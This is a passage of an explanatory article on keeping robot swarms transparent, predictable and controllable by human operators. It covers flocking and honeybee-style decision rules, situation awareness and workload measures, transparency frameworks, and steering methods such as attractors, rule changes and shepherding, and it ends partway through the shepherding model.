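# Transparent and predictable human control of robot swarms

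## What is a robot swarm, and why is it hard to oversee?

A robot swarm is a large group of robots that coordinate mainly by sensing and messaging the robots near them, with no central controller planning each robot's actions. The idea comes from ants, honeybees, birds and fish. Engineers value swarms because they can keep working when single robots fail and can grow without a redesign. They have proposed swarms for environmental monitoring, exploration, and search and rescue. Suppose that 200 small drones search a flooded town for stranded people while one person, the operator, supervises them from a command vehicle. The field that studies how people and swarms work together is called human-swarm interaction.

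*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) was the first survey of the field. At the time, most swarms had operated only in laboratories or simulations. *A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026) reports that one person has since supervised 174 ground and air vehicles.

A swarm can run without a controller, but Kolling and colleagues gave three reasons to keep a person in charge. An operator can notice and make up for weaknesses in the robots' own decision-making, supply information the robots cannot sense, and tell them when the aim of the mission has changed. In the flood, a neighbour may phone in about a family in an attic that no camera can see, or the incident commander may decide that delivering medicine now matters more than mapping. Barca adds that somebody has to take responsibility for decisions when the task is dangerous.

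### Swarms and centrally planned groups

A central computer could control the same 200 drones by collecting data from all of them, solving one planning problem for the whole group and sending each drone its own instructions. According to *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025), a central planner can achieve high performance because it can weigh every robot's needs against the common goal. But it must also keep running, stay in contact with every robot and have enough computing power to plan for all of them.

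*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) lists six conditions for a swarm: there are several agents, they are similar to one another, they produce a recognisable group behaviour, they sense their surroundings and act on what they sense, they influence one another locally, and they have no leader or outside control. A flock of starlings meets all six. A drone light show looks like a swarm but usually fails two of the conditions, because its drones make no decisions of their own and follow an external plan.

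Different mechanisms can produce the same motion, so watching the motion is not enough to identify the mechanism. Vega and Nowzari give the example of six equally spaced objects moving around a circle. The objects could be parts of one rotating frame, like the figures on a merry-go-round, or separate bodies on fixed paths. They could also be robots that turn one way when they see another robot and the other way when they see none, or robots with a controller written specifically to make circles. The recorded paths can be identical in every case, but an operator will see the difference when something changes. If one robot drops out, those on fixed paths continue as before, while those that steer by sight react to what they now see, and the circle may change size or break up.

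If interpreted strictly, a ban on outside control would exclude any swarm that takes orders, and Vega and Nowzari concede that this condition is difficult. Kolling and colleagues define swarms by their local control laws and allow for an operator who sets goals or influences the group without planning each route. Research on human control needs this looser definition.

The boundary between central and local control is also becoming less sharp in practice. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, propose robots that follow a central plan while conditions allow and otherwise fall back on local rules. In a search inside buildings, a subgroup that loses radio contact would stay together, continue its task and reconcile its findings with the central record once back in range. The switch can happen region by region, so some robots may be following the plan while others are not. This protects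 the search from a single broken link, but the operator also has to keep track of which robots are following the plan.

### How local rules produce collective motion

The best-known local rules come from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate flocks without scripting the path of every bird, and gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules in falling order of priority:

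1. Repulsion: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Alignment: match their speed and heading.
3. Attraction: stay close to them.

A common simplification replaces the order of priority with a weighted sum. At each time step,

change in velocity = a × (push away from neighbours that are too close) + b × (neighbours' average velocity − own velocity) + c × (neighbours' average position − own position)

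where a, b and c set the strength of each rule. Take a drone flying north at 5 metres per second whose neighbours are, on average, flying east at the same speed. If b is 0.1, alignment alone leaves it flying north at 4.5 and east at 0.5. Its neighbours are meanwhile adjusting to it, and to other drones that it cannot detect. A turn that begins at one edge can therefore pass through the whole flock, although no drone has an instruction to turn the flock.

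A group pattern like this, which nobody wrote into any single robot's rules, is called an emergent behaviour. The same rules can produce different patterns. Kolling and colleagues describe a 2002 model by Couzin and colleagues, also built from repulsion, alignment and attraction, in which the same animals can form a loose cluster, a rotating ring or a group travelling in parallel. The outcome depends on the distances at which each rule applies and on how the animals start out. An operator who had read the robots' whole program would therefore still need to know these distances and the starting positions to predict the pattern. Even Reynolds, who wrote his flocking program himself, complained as deadlines approached that its flocks were uncooperative.

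Some definitions of emergence require the observer to be surprised. Under those definitions, a flock's behaviour would stop being emergent once an operator learned to foresee it. A definition without surprise is more useful here because experiments can then test whether people can foresee emergent behaviour.

### How a hub-based collective chooses

Flocking rules govern how robots move, but a hub-based collective also makes choices. Its robots explore from a base, return, and build up support there for one of the options they have found. In the flood, the options might be dry places where rescuers could set up a landing ground.

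*Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and Passino, 2006) describes how honeybees choose a nest. In a swarm of some 10,000 bees, a few hundred scouts do all the searching. A scout that finds a good cavity returns and performs a waggle dance, whose direction and length show other scouts where to fly. She dances more circuits for a better site and so recruits more scouts to it. The swarm acts when a site's supporters reach a threshold number, called a quorum. Preparations for flight began once about 15 scouts were at one site together, which implies about 150 visiting it overall.

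A swarm can reach a quorum before its members agree. When Seeley and colleagues offered bee swarms two equally good boxes, the swarms routinely took off while scouts were still dancing for both. In another test, the researchers spread the scouts over five boxes at one location so that no single box filled up. The swarms then took 442 minutes on average to take off, compared with 196 minutes when there was one box.

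Robot versions keep the same steps. In the simulation by Jain, Dwivedi and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Prediction of Hub-Based Swarms*, each robot is at any time observing at the hub, exploring, assessing a site, recruiting for it or travelling. March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues (2023), in *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm*, used a simple formula for recruitment. The chance that an uncommitted robot starts to advertise site j is

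p_j = (1 − λ)π_j + λf_j

Here π_j is the chance that a robot discovers site j alone, f_j is the share of robots already advertising it, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much robots copy one another. As an invented example, suppose two sites are equally easy to find (π = 0.2 for both), λ is 0.8, and 30 per cent of the robots advertise site A and 10 per cent site B. The chance of joining A is 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28, and of joining B, 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. The site with more robots advertising it therefore attracts more new ones, which extends its lead. Site quality affects the choice because robots advertise a better site for longer, which raises its share.

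March-Pons and colleagues ran this model on up to 35 Kilobots, robots about 3 centimetres across that exchange messages of at most 9 bytes over roughly 10 centimetres. How strongly the group agreed depended on the formula and on the robots' crowding and movement, because crowding and movement determine which robots receive each other's messages.

The swarm can also choose the wrong site. Robots find nearby sites sooner and assess them faster, so a mediocre site close to the hub may reach a quorum before a better one far away. *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (Cody, Roundtree and Adams, 2020) tested a correction that makes robots supporting nearby sites wait and those supporting distant sites recruit more often. Without human help, the corrected swarm was 57 per cent more accurate when the best site was harder to evaluate, though it took longer to decide. An operator cannot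 tell from the size of a growing majority alone whether the site's quality or its closeness produced it.

### Why watching the robots is not enough

In an invented example, each drone in a swarm of 200 sends five values every second: two for position, and one each for heading, battery charge and current activity. The swarm therefore sends 1,000 values a second. If an operator needed only half a second to read all five values from one drone, checking every drone once would take 100 seconds. In that time 100,000 values would arrive, and the operator would read 1,000 of them, or one per cent. A drone moving at 2 metres per second would by then be up to 200 metres from where the operator saw it.

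Even a complete reading would leave out the interactions between drones, and 200 drones form 19,900 pairs. Jain and colleagues point out that the number of possible states of a collective grows quickly with its size. Their model has seven activities, three of which are kinds of travel. If we count only how many robots are doing each activity, ten robots have 8,008 possible arrangements and 200 robots have nearly 99 billion. These counts don't include where the robots are or which site they favour.

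The data may not reach the operator anyway. *Active Matter as a framework for living systems-inspired Robophysics* (2025) argues that robots in growing swarms must limit what they transmit, when, and to whom. Reports to the operator compete for the same communication capacity, and delays make them out of date. Still, less data need not mean worse control. Kolling and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which operators guided a foraging swarm while receiving one robot's position at each step, a summary of the group's centre and average heading, or every robot's position. Operators performed about as well with the summary as with every robot's position. The experiment measured performance on one task, so it gives little evidence of what the operators understood. Later studies of simplified displays had mixed results, according to a review in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*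 (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020).

Inspecting a few robots does not solve the problem, because no single robot holds the group's decision. Most honeybees in a colony never visit a candidate site, and most of those that do see only one, according to the 2020 review *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. Likewise, an operator who inspects a drone recruiting for the school roof cannot learn from it that the hospital car park is three supporters short of its quorum.

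A swarm's operator doesn't have to give orders one robot at a time. Kolling and colleagues describe the operator's effort with notation from computer science. Directing n independent robots in turn takes effort that grows in proportion to n, written O(n). Drawing a search area on a map for the whole swarm takes one action however many robots there are, written O(1). This notation covers only the effort of commanding the swarm. Checking whether the swarm is doing what the command meant is a separate task, which may take more than one action even when the command took only one.

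### What operators know, and how researchers measure it

An operator relies on a mental model, an internal account of how the swarm works, to explain and predict its behaviour. Suppose the operator believes that the swarm's 200 drones decide by majority, and so expects them to commit to a site only when 101 support it. If the quorum is 30 per cent, as in the simulations of Roundtree and colleagues, the swarm commits at 60, and the operator may intervene too late despite having read every number on the screen correctly.

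Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of the current situation. It is usually defined as having three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what comes next. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, identified attention and working memory as its main limits, and mental models as one way around them. Researchers test the three levels with situation awareness probes, which are questions they ask operators during a task, and score the answers against what the system was doing.

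| Level | In the flood search | A possible probe |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 45 drones support the school roof | How many drones support the school? |
| Comprehension | The school leads because it is close to the hub; few drones have seen the hospital | Which site have the fewest drones inspected? |
| Projection | The school will reach 60 supporters within two minutes | Which site will the collective choose? |

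Probe questions interrupt the operator's work and may prompt them to look at something they would otherwise have missed. Scores are also hard to interpret without knowing the number of options, because an operator choosing between two sites would be right half the time by guessing.

Researchers usually measure workload, the demand that a task places on a person, by asking the person directly. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. A high performance rating means poor performance. In the full version, people also compare the six items in 15 pairs, and each item's weight is the number of times they pick it as the more important. For example, an operator might rate mental demand at 80 (weight 5), time pressure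 at 70 (weight 4), effort at 60 (weight 3), frustration at 40 (weight 2), performance at 30 (weight 1) and physical demand at 10 (weight 0). The weighted average is then 970 ÷ 15, or about 65 out of 100.

*Investigating the Task Load* (2025) calls the NASA Task Load Index the de facto method in its field. But the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, credits the index with meeting only 38 per cent of the catalogue's quality guidelines for questionnaire construction (*NASA Task Load Index (TLX)*, 2025).

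The score also depends only on the demands that operators report. A transparent display, which is designed to help operators understand the swarm, may lower the score without improving any of their answers to probes. An operator can honestly report a light load after ceasing to check the drones, or a heavy one after realising that the swarm is settling on the wrong landing site.

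## What do transparency and predictability mean for a swarm?

Researchers call a system transparent when its operator can tell what it is doing, why, and what it will do next, but they disagree about what kind of thing transparency is. Roundtree and colleagues found that earlier authors had defined it as a communication, process, method, mechanism, property, emergent characteristic, explanation, or quality of an interface.

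How a designer checks for transparency depends on its definition. Inspecting the screen is enough if transparency means the information displayed there, but the designer also has to question operators if it means their understanding.

### Three levels of information about an agent

Robotics researchers commonly use the definition behind the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) framework, which Chen and colleagues introduced at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. They treat transparency as a quality of an interface: how well it helps an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. An agent here is a machine or program that chooses its own actions. The framework sorts what the operator needs into three levels:

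1. What is going on, and what is the agent trying to achieve?
2. Why is the agent doing it?
3. What should the operator expect to happen?

For a single drone in the flood, level 1 might be that it is flying to the school to assess the roof as a landing ground. Level 2 would add that another drone recruited it to assess the school, and level 3 that it will arrive in 40 seconds with enough charge to inspect one more site.

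The three SAT levels follow Endsley's levels of situation awareness, but they describe what an interface offers rather than what a person knows. An operator can fail to take in anything a display offers, so "level 3" describes the display's design. Only a situation awareness probe can test whether the operator correctly predicts what the swarm will do.

According to Roundtree and colleagues, the framework also draws on a model of trust, which describes automation by its purpose, process and performance, and on the Beliefs, Desires and Intentions framework. Designers use the latter to build software agents around stored facts, goals and adopted plans. It suits robots that make plans, but a drone that follows Reynolds's flocking rules has no plan to report. A designer would have to estimate the flock's intention from the movements of many drones, and the estimate could be wrong.

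Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues extended the framework in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), where they argued that as agents turn from tools into teammates, transparency has to run in both directions. For swarms, *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) proposed five groups of indicators for the interface: mission performance, interaction, mission complexity, swarm automation and the state of the human. Indicators of the human's state would allow a swarm to take on more of the work when its operator is overloaded.

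Adjusting a swarm's autonomy to its operator's mental state can make the swarm harder to predict. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), an ethical review of human-swarm teams in disaster response, describes systems that estimate this state from brain activity, heart rate, breathing and eye movements, and then change how much the swarm does by itself. The system accumulates information about the operator, who may not know which measurement triggered a change or why. Longo warns that this imbalance can lead operators to rely on the system too much, lose situation awareness or become unable to intervene.

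### Transparency as a design principle

Definitions of transparency and predictability written for one machine don't transfer easily to hundreds. Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams (2019), in *Transparency*, noted that earlier research on swarm transparency had assumed perfect communication. Real swarms will not have it, so a workable standard of transparency can't require telling the operator everything.

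Roundtree and colleagues (2020) instead define transparency as a principle for designing the whole exchange between operator and collective. The information they exchange should be easy to use and help the operator understand the collective's intent, roles, interactions, performance, plans and reasoning. Five factors are directly related to transparency: information, understanding, explainability, usability and performance. Designers make a display transparent through explainability and usability, and researchers use performance to assess the result. The timing, frequency and quantity of information also matter, so adding information can make a display less transparent.

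This definition usefully treats the collective, rather than the single robot, as the thing to understand. Its use of performance as a measure needs more care. A team may choose better landing sites because the operator understands the swarm, because the swarm's algorithm is good, or because the operator approves whatever site is in the lead. Roundtree and colleagues therefore measured operators' comprehension as well as the team's results.

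### The Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture

Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, write that "transparency" is widely used but poorly defined, and that some people treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Their architecture, HST3, places interpretability, explainability and predictability under transparency. Under this scheme, producing explanations is not enough to make a swarm transparent.

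Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet (2022), in *JSwarm*, give formal definitions of the same four terms. Hussein Abbass is also an author of HST3.

- **Interpretability** is a mapping from a sentence in one language to a sentence in another, for example from a robot's internal representation to words a person can read.
- **Explainability** gives teammates the reasons for a robot's goals, behaviours and actions at a particular time.
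- **Predictability** is a projection from some known facts to others, which lets teammates prepare for what the robot will do.
- **Transparency** is a function that decides how much of the other three one agent makes visible to another.

Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet use shepherding to show how these fit into a robot's decisions. In their example, an outside robot guides a swarm that moves away from it, as a sheepdog guides sheep. The sheepdog robot senses its own position, the flock and the destination. It receives a goal from a person or sets one itself, then selects a behaviour, either collecting a stray or driving the gathered flock. A planner turns that behaviour into a series of velocities.

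In their example, a stray stands at the point (20, 20), the flock's centre is at (50, 50), and the sheepdog heads for (15, 15), behind the stray. Interpretability translates the sheepdog's velocity into the statement that it is going to a collection point. Explainability adds the reason, that one animal has left the flock. Predictability adds that the sheepdog will start driving the flock once the stray has rejoined it. The same translation also works in reverse, turning a person's instruction into velocities.

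Timing limits how much of this an operator can receive. In another of their examples, a robot makes a new plan every 5 seconds and explains itself every 20 seconds, so each message must cover four plans. If composing a message took 25 seconds, the explanations would fall behind and the robot would have to leave some actions unexplained.

Under the formal definition of predictability, a computer can project facts forward with no person present, but in the everyday sense a swarm is predictable only if its operator can foresee what it will do. Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet accept that prediction relies on the mental model of whoever is predicting, but they consider this less of a concern in their example because the shepherding problem is simple and each statement corresponds exactly to a movement rule. However, a person can know exactly where the sheepdog is going without knowing how the flock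 will react when it arrives.

Hepworth and colleagues present transparency as a key contributor to situation awareness, which in turn supports effective and trustworthy teaming. *On the Premise of a Swarm Guidance Ontology for Human-Swarm Teaming* (2022) similarly argues that transparency requires continuously interpreting the information passing between person and swarm, so that both can form a shared understanding. The paper proposes an ontology, a formal list of shared concepts, for this purpose. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) places Hepworth and colleagues' work among frameworks that build on SAT to support trust and assurance.

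The claim that transparency leads to situation awareness can become circular. If a swarm counts as transparent only when its operator can predict it, then the operator of a transparent swarm has the projection level of situation awareness by definition. Researchers can avoid this by defining transparency as what the interface shows, varying what it shows, and measuring situation awareness separately with probes. The link between transparency and trust needs its own test, because an operator who comes to understand an unreliable swarm should trust it less.

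### Adding people to a self-adapting loop

Software engineers often build self-adapting systems around a loop called MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with a shared base of knowledge. A drone in mist might monitor how far its camera can see, work out that it can no longer search properly, plan to fly lower and then do so. Engineers normally design these loops to take people out of the process. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) introduces a version called MAPE-K-HMT that brings them back in.

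| Part of the loop | Ordinary task | Addition for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collect data on the system and its surroundings | Collect the person's goals, instructions, workload and response times |
| Analyse | Decide whether to adapt | Show live and past states, so that the person can examine what the machine did and why |
| Plan | Choose an adaptation | Let the person change goals and plans; adjust alerts if the person is responding slowly |
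| Execute | Carry out the plan | Share the work between person and machine |
| Knowledge | Store models of the system and its goals | Store models that inform the person or pass the person's input to the machine |

The models in the last row are runtime models, meaning descriptions of the system that the software keeps up to date while it runs. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe six of them for Drone Response, their system for sending several drones on emergency missions:

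- A **task model** merges the possible activities of all active drones into one diagram and marks each drone's current activity with a coloured token. In their example, one of five drones is on standby, two are searching, one is keeping watch and one has detected a victim.
- An **alert model** always shows essential alerts. It ranks the others from 1 to 5 and shows them only while the total stays below a limit.
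- An **explanation model** fills in a template with an event, an action and a reason. A drone might report mist, a descent of 8 metres and limited visibility.
- A **model for requests from the drone** uses two scores from the drone's vision software: how probable it is that an object is a person, and how reliable that judgement is under current conditions. If reliability is low, the drone asks the operator to confirm or reject the sighting. If no answer comes in time, the decision returns to the drone and the system logs a human failure to respond.
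- A **model for requests from the operator** enables only the controls that make sense at that moment. The button for live video, for instance, is off while a drone flies home with its camera switched off.
- A **conflict model** looks for cycles in which person and machine keep undoing each other's actions. If sunlight reflected from a river triggers a drone's emergency landing, an operator may order it to climb, only for the drone to start landing again when it regains control. One simple remedy is to restrict the drone's autonomy until the operator restores it.

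Cleland-Huang and colleagues illustrate the last problem with the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which flight software pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. In such a conflict, the commands of whichever side is faster tend to prevail, and that is usually the machine. The difference in speed also means that a still picture of the system is out of date within seconds, so the operator needs a continuously updated display and a record of past events.

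MAPE-K-HMT divides the subject differently from HST3. Cleland-Huang and colleagues group eight "teaming factors" under three goals. Transparency consists of observability and predictability. Augmented cognition covers directing attention, exploring solutions and adapting, while coordination covers the ability to direct the machine, calibrated trust and common ground. They put their explanation model under augmented cognition, whereas Hepworth and colleagues make explainability part of transparency.

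The two designs also suit different kinds of group. Each drone in Drone Response runs its own loop, but a ground control station coordinates the mission, so the drones are closer to a centrally planned group than to a flock. None of the six models is designed to detect a pattern that arises from local rules.

### A swarm that is predictable but unexplained

Roundtree and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Walker and colleagues in which operators controlled a swarm over a delayed communication link. Some operators had a display that predicted where each robot would be 20 seconds later but didn't explain the prediction. Despite the delay, they performed as well as operators who had no delay.

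Such a display offers SAT levels 1 and 3 but not level 2. In Hepworth and colleagues' scheme, it provides predictability but not explainability, so the swarm is only partly transparent. Cleland-Huang and colleagues' account is harder to apply because it describes observability in two ways. Their list of factors defines it as visible progress, which the display would provide, but elsewhere they include the reasons for adaptations, which it would not. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (2018), a short review of work on people and robots that share control, has the same ambiguity. It reports that transparency commonly means observability and predictability, then adds that this includes understanding why the system acts.

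A forecast is enough for some tasks. If the display shows that the flock will clear a bridge, the operator can leave it alone. Other decisions depend on knowing why the swarm is doing what it does. Suppose the display correctly shows that the school roof will reach its quorum of 60 drones in two minutes. The operator knows how much time is left to intervene, but not whether the school is ahead because it is a better site or only because it is closer to the hub. Without that information, the operator can't tell whether to send more drones to the hospital car park.

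### A swarm that is explained but unpredictable

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) studied people working with a single AI agent. The researchers explained the agent's behaviour by showing which subtask it had chosen, such as serving a plate. The agent had learned by trial and reward, and its policy did not plan beyond the next time step. An explanation could therefore be correct when it appeared without being a reliable guide to what the agent would do next.

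The study concludes that explaining a reactive agent is necessary but not enough to make it the teammate participants wanted. To commit to future actions, the agent would need to plan more than one time step ahead. One participant wanted the agent to notice a human mistake and then wait or suggest a correction, but it could not do this because it had no model of the person's goals and treated the person's position as part of the room's geometry. The experiment did not involve a swarm, but robots that follow flocking rules are reactive in the same sense.

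When a robot's rule involves chance, an operator who knows the whole rule can explain the robot's behaviour but may not be able to predict it reliably. In the recruitment example with March-Pons and colleagues' formula, an uncommitted robot had a 0.28 chance of joining site A, a 0.12 chance of joining site B and a 0.60 chance of joining neither. An operator who knew the formula and its numbers could fully explain how each robot chooses. But the best prediction for any one robot, that it stays uncommitted, would be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

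The group is easier to predict over a single step. If 100 uncommitted robots choose independently with these chances, about 28 will join site A, and the number will be between 19 and 37 in roughly 95 per cent of cases. Forecasts further ahead are less certain because each round of recruitment changes the chances for the next. Anyone who calls a swarm predictable therefore needs to say whether they mean one robot or the group, and how far ahead.

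For Longo, explanations should give people reasons suited to the situation, so that they can predict what the system will do and intervene. Longo's example is a brief message that the system prioritised a location because of an 85 per cent thermal match and unusual movement. This gives an operator a reason to check the location, but doesn't show where the swarm will search next. Hepworth and colleagues separate explainability from predictability, which is more useful here because it prompts a designer to test each one.

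### A group that is unreadable though every robot is readable

Suppose the flock of 200 drones approaches a church tower. Each drone reports its position, its next movement and the true reason for that movement, such as avoiding the drone beside it. An operator could read all 200 reports without learning that the flock is about to split and that half of it will pass out of radio range. Longo notes more generally that explanations alone may not reveal distributed coordination or emergent behaviour.

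Whether this swarm meets the SAT definition depends on what counts as the agent. The display supplies all three levels for each of the 200 drones but none for the flock as a whole. The task view in Drone Response would have the same problem with a larger group. Its tokens can show that 120 drones are searching and 80 are returning, but not that the searchers are drifting apart.

Shepherding avoids part of the problem by giving the operator one sheepdog robot to understand instead of a whole flock. Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet suggest that the software could also report what the flock is doing. This would require measures of the flock as a whole, such as how widely it has spread or whether it has split. Roundtree and colleagues' definition fits this case best because it requires the operator to comprehend the collective. Watching the flock may also help if its motion is legible, meaning that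 an observer can infer a goal from it.

### Have operators tested either architecture?

Hepworth and colleagues propose HST3, which draws together existing definitions, and they mention no experiment with operators in their abstract. A year later, Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet still described the transparency of their related design as a hypothesis to test in more complex settings, and listed human studies as future work. They wanted those studies to use a complex scenario because people might find a simple one trivial and see no need for explanations.

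MAPE-K-HMT has more practical work behind it. Drone Response has flown with physical drones, and its developers have run formal user studies of its interfaces, all in a simulator. Cleland-Huang and colleagues point out that the interface is identical for simulated and physical drones, and that in their experience simulator findings have held up in field tests. They also call for further experiments in real settings, which are noisier, less stable and more stressful.

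By 2022 they had built prototypes of all six runtime models but integrated only some into the full system. They describe the paper as a vision supported by examples. The simulator studies can therefore provide evidence for particular screens and alerts, but cannot show that operators understand or predict the drones better when the whole loop is running.

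## How can one person steer many robots?

An operator can steer a swarm by commanding a few of its robots, changing what the robots sense around them, changing the rules they follow, sending in an outside robot that they move away from, or adding support for one option in a collective decision. Each method requires different knowledge, such as which drones will follow the one the operator pilots or what pattern a new rule will produce.

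Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, sorted the controls for hub-based collectives into four categories:

- **Control by association:** the operator directs a few members, which influence the rest.
- **Environmental control:** the operator places real or virtual objects that the robots can sense.
- **Parametric control:** the operator changes numbers in the robots' rules, such as how long they advertise a site.
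- **Strategic control:** the operator gives the swarm a goal or selects a whole behaviour, such as finding a new base.

Strategic control takes the least effort because the operator can ignore the swarm's internal workings. But Crandall and colleagues point out that it is also risky, because the robots have no model of strategy and so cannot correct a poor strategic decision.

### Commanding selected robots

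*Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) describes a simulator in which each participant steered one robot while the others ran by themselves. Once the participant's robot had a target's location, the participant could press a button to broadcast it, and a red circle showed how far the message would reach. A second button sent the robot to the target, where it stayed until the trial ended. Before pressing this second button, participants had to judge whether enough other robots had received the location.

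The steered robot's path is easy to foresee, but its influence on the others is harder to predict because it depends on which robots come within range and which ones those robots meet afterwards. A drone that flies too fast for its neighbours may leave them behind.

Operators can also feel the state of these connections through the control device. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) tested this with 20 participants, who flew a group of aerial robots by steering one robot, several selected robots or the group's centre. Touch feedback shortened the task when participants steered a single robot, and they rated it as more intuitive when they steered the centre. The rating doesn't show that participants could predict when the group would lose contact.

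### Changing the environment or the goal

An operator can also influence the robots without commanding them directly, by placing something for them to react to. Crandall and colleagues built a virtual attractor, "bug bait", and a virtual repellent, "bug bomb". In the flood, the operator might place an attractor over the hospital car park so that more drones inspect it. The operator can easily foresee the general direction of the effect, but not its strength. In Crandall and colleagues' example, an operator must move a swarm's base out of an area that will soon become dangerous. If the attractor is too strong, the robots search only around it and may settle on a poor site nearby. If it is too weak, they may choose an excellent site that is still in danger.

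Early experiments gave conflicting results about whether such indirect commands suit untrained people. In a 2013 experiment by Kolling and colleagues, operators of a foraging swarm did worse with attractive beacons than with direct commands to robots, especially when there were many robots and obstacles. In *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction*, Patel, Xu and Pinciroli (2019) asked whether this depended on the task. Their tablet application let a user drag the image of an object to its destination, and the robots would then push the real object there. The user could also drag individual robots.

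Ten people new to the system moved an object, first by controlling up to four robots directly and then with the option of commanding the goal as well. The median number of interactions fell from 52 to 1, and participants reported a lower workload. A median of 1 means that at least half of them gave a single command, so the result supports commanding the goal more than combining it with direct control.

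Robot-level commands were useful in a separate test with five robots and two objects. One object had only one robot assigned to it and didn't move until a person reassigned other robots to it. An operator who commands only the goal can predict where the object should end up, but needs to look at the robots to find out why it isn't moving.

An operator can also state a goal by drawing a shape. In *Freehand Sketching for End-User Programming of Robot Swarms* (2026), 20 participants sketched formations of their own choice for a swarm to take up, and the study evaluated how usable people found the method. A sketch shows the operator what the finished formation should look like, but not which robot will go where or what the group will look like on the way.

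### Changing the robots' rules

Parametric controls affect the whole swarm at once, and the operator doesn't need to watch each robot afterwards. For example, if drones keep advertising poor landing sites, the operator can shorten the time they spend advertising so that more of them keep searching. But Crandall and colleagues consider these controls unintuitive, because the operator has to work out how a change in one robot's rule will affect the group's behaviour.

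In *Fluidic Body*, Eguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by giving people parameters they already understand. Their controller treats each robot as a particle in a simulated fluid. The outline of the operator's hand marks the area for the robots to fill, and raising the hand spreads them out. An open hand makes the fluid soft, so the group flows around obstacles, and a closed hand makes it hard, so the group can push things. The soft and hard settings differ mainly in viscosity, which sets how strongly neighbouring robots match their velocities. The hard setting also packs the robots more closely.

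Eguchi and colleagues first tested 16 simulated robots without a human operator, running each setting 50 times on two tasks. The baseline was a common collision-avoidance method with fixed parameters.

| Controller | Runs in which all robots passed the obstacles | Runs in which the robots delivered the object |
|---|---|---|
| Soft fluid | 49 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Hard fluid | 35 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
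| Fixed baseline | 8 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Neither fluid setting was best at both tasks. Soft robots spread around the object and some pushed it the wrong way, while hard groups sometimes left a robot stuck in a recess. The operator therefore has to predict which setting will suit the situation.

Seventeen people then controlled the simulated robots in virtual reality, after about ten minutes' practice with each controller. The hardest task required them to push an object out of a passage and bring every robot through within 120 seconds. All 17 succeeded with the fluid controller, compared with 8 with the baseline. On this task, their mean workload on the NASA Task Load Index was 30 out of 100 with the fluid controller and 63 with the baseline. They also reported a stronger sense that the swarm's movements were their own when using the fluid controller. On the two simpler tasks, the controllers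 did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

Nobody told participants which setting to use for each task, but they chose the ones that had worked best in the automated tests. This is some evidence that they could anticipate the effect of softening or hardening the group, although the study did not test their predictions directly. The fluid controller's advantage over the baseline may not come from adjustable softness alone, because the two also positioned the robots differently. The baseline assigned each robot to a joint of the hand, whereas the fluid controller let the robots arrange themselves inside the hand's outline.

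Eguchi and colleagues also let visitors to a 2025 conference steer physical robots and collected 88 responses. Visitors rated the feeling that their hand directly controlled the swarm at an average of 3.8 on a five-point scale, but there was no baseline for comparison. The most common complaint was delay. The robots received commands only every tenth of a second and had to turn before they could move. With such delays, an operator who knows exactly how a fluid behaves may still misjudge when the robots will respond.

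### Shepherding from outside

The methods described so far all need robots that can receive a command or sense a virtual object. Shepherding needs only a group that moves away from an intruder, so it also works on birds, fish and sheep. *JSwarm* distinguishes a leader, which guides a swarm from the inside, from a sheepdog, which guides it from the outside without changing the swarm's own rules.

Strömbom, Mann and colleagues (2014), in *Solving the shepherding problem*, proposed the model on which much later work builds. It has N guided agents, which could be sheep or robots, and one shepherd, which plays the part of the dog. An agent more than 65 metres from the shepherd mostly stays where it is. Within that distance, it chooses a new direction at each time step by adding five influences:

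new direction = h × (previous direction) + c × (direction to the centre of its nearest neighbours) + ρ_a × (direction away from agents that are too close) + ρ_s × (direction away from the shepherd) + e × (random direction)

The typical weights are h = 0.5, c = 1.05, ρ_a = 2, ρ_s = 1 and e = 0.3. Repulsion between agents (ρ_a) has the largest weight because it keeps them from collapsing onto one another. Attraction to neighbours (c) slightly outweighs repulsion from the shepherd (ρ_s) because real sheep tend to bunch together when a dog approaches. Agents are "too close" when they are within a distance r_a of each other, typically 2 metres. At each step, the agent moves 1 metre in the direction of the weighted sum, however long that sum is.

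The shepherd needs to know whether the flock is together. It measures the distance from the flock's centre to the furthest agent and compares it with

f(N) = r_a × N^(2/3)

The radius of a perfectly round, evenly packed flock would grow with the square root of N. The larger exponent leaves room for irregular flocks. At each time step the shepherd follows three rules:

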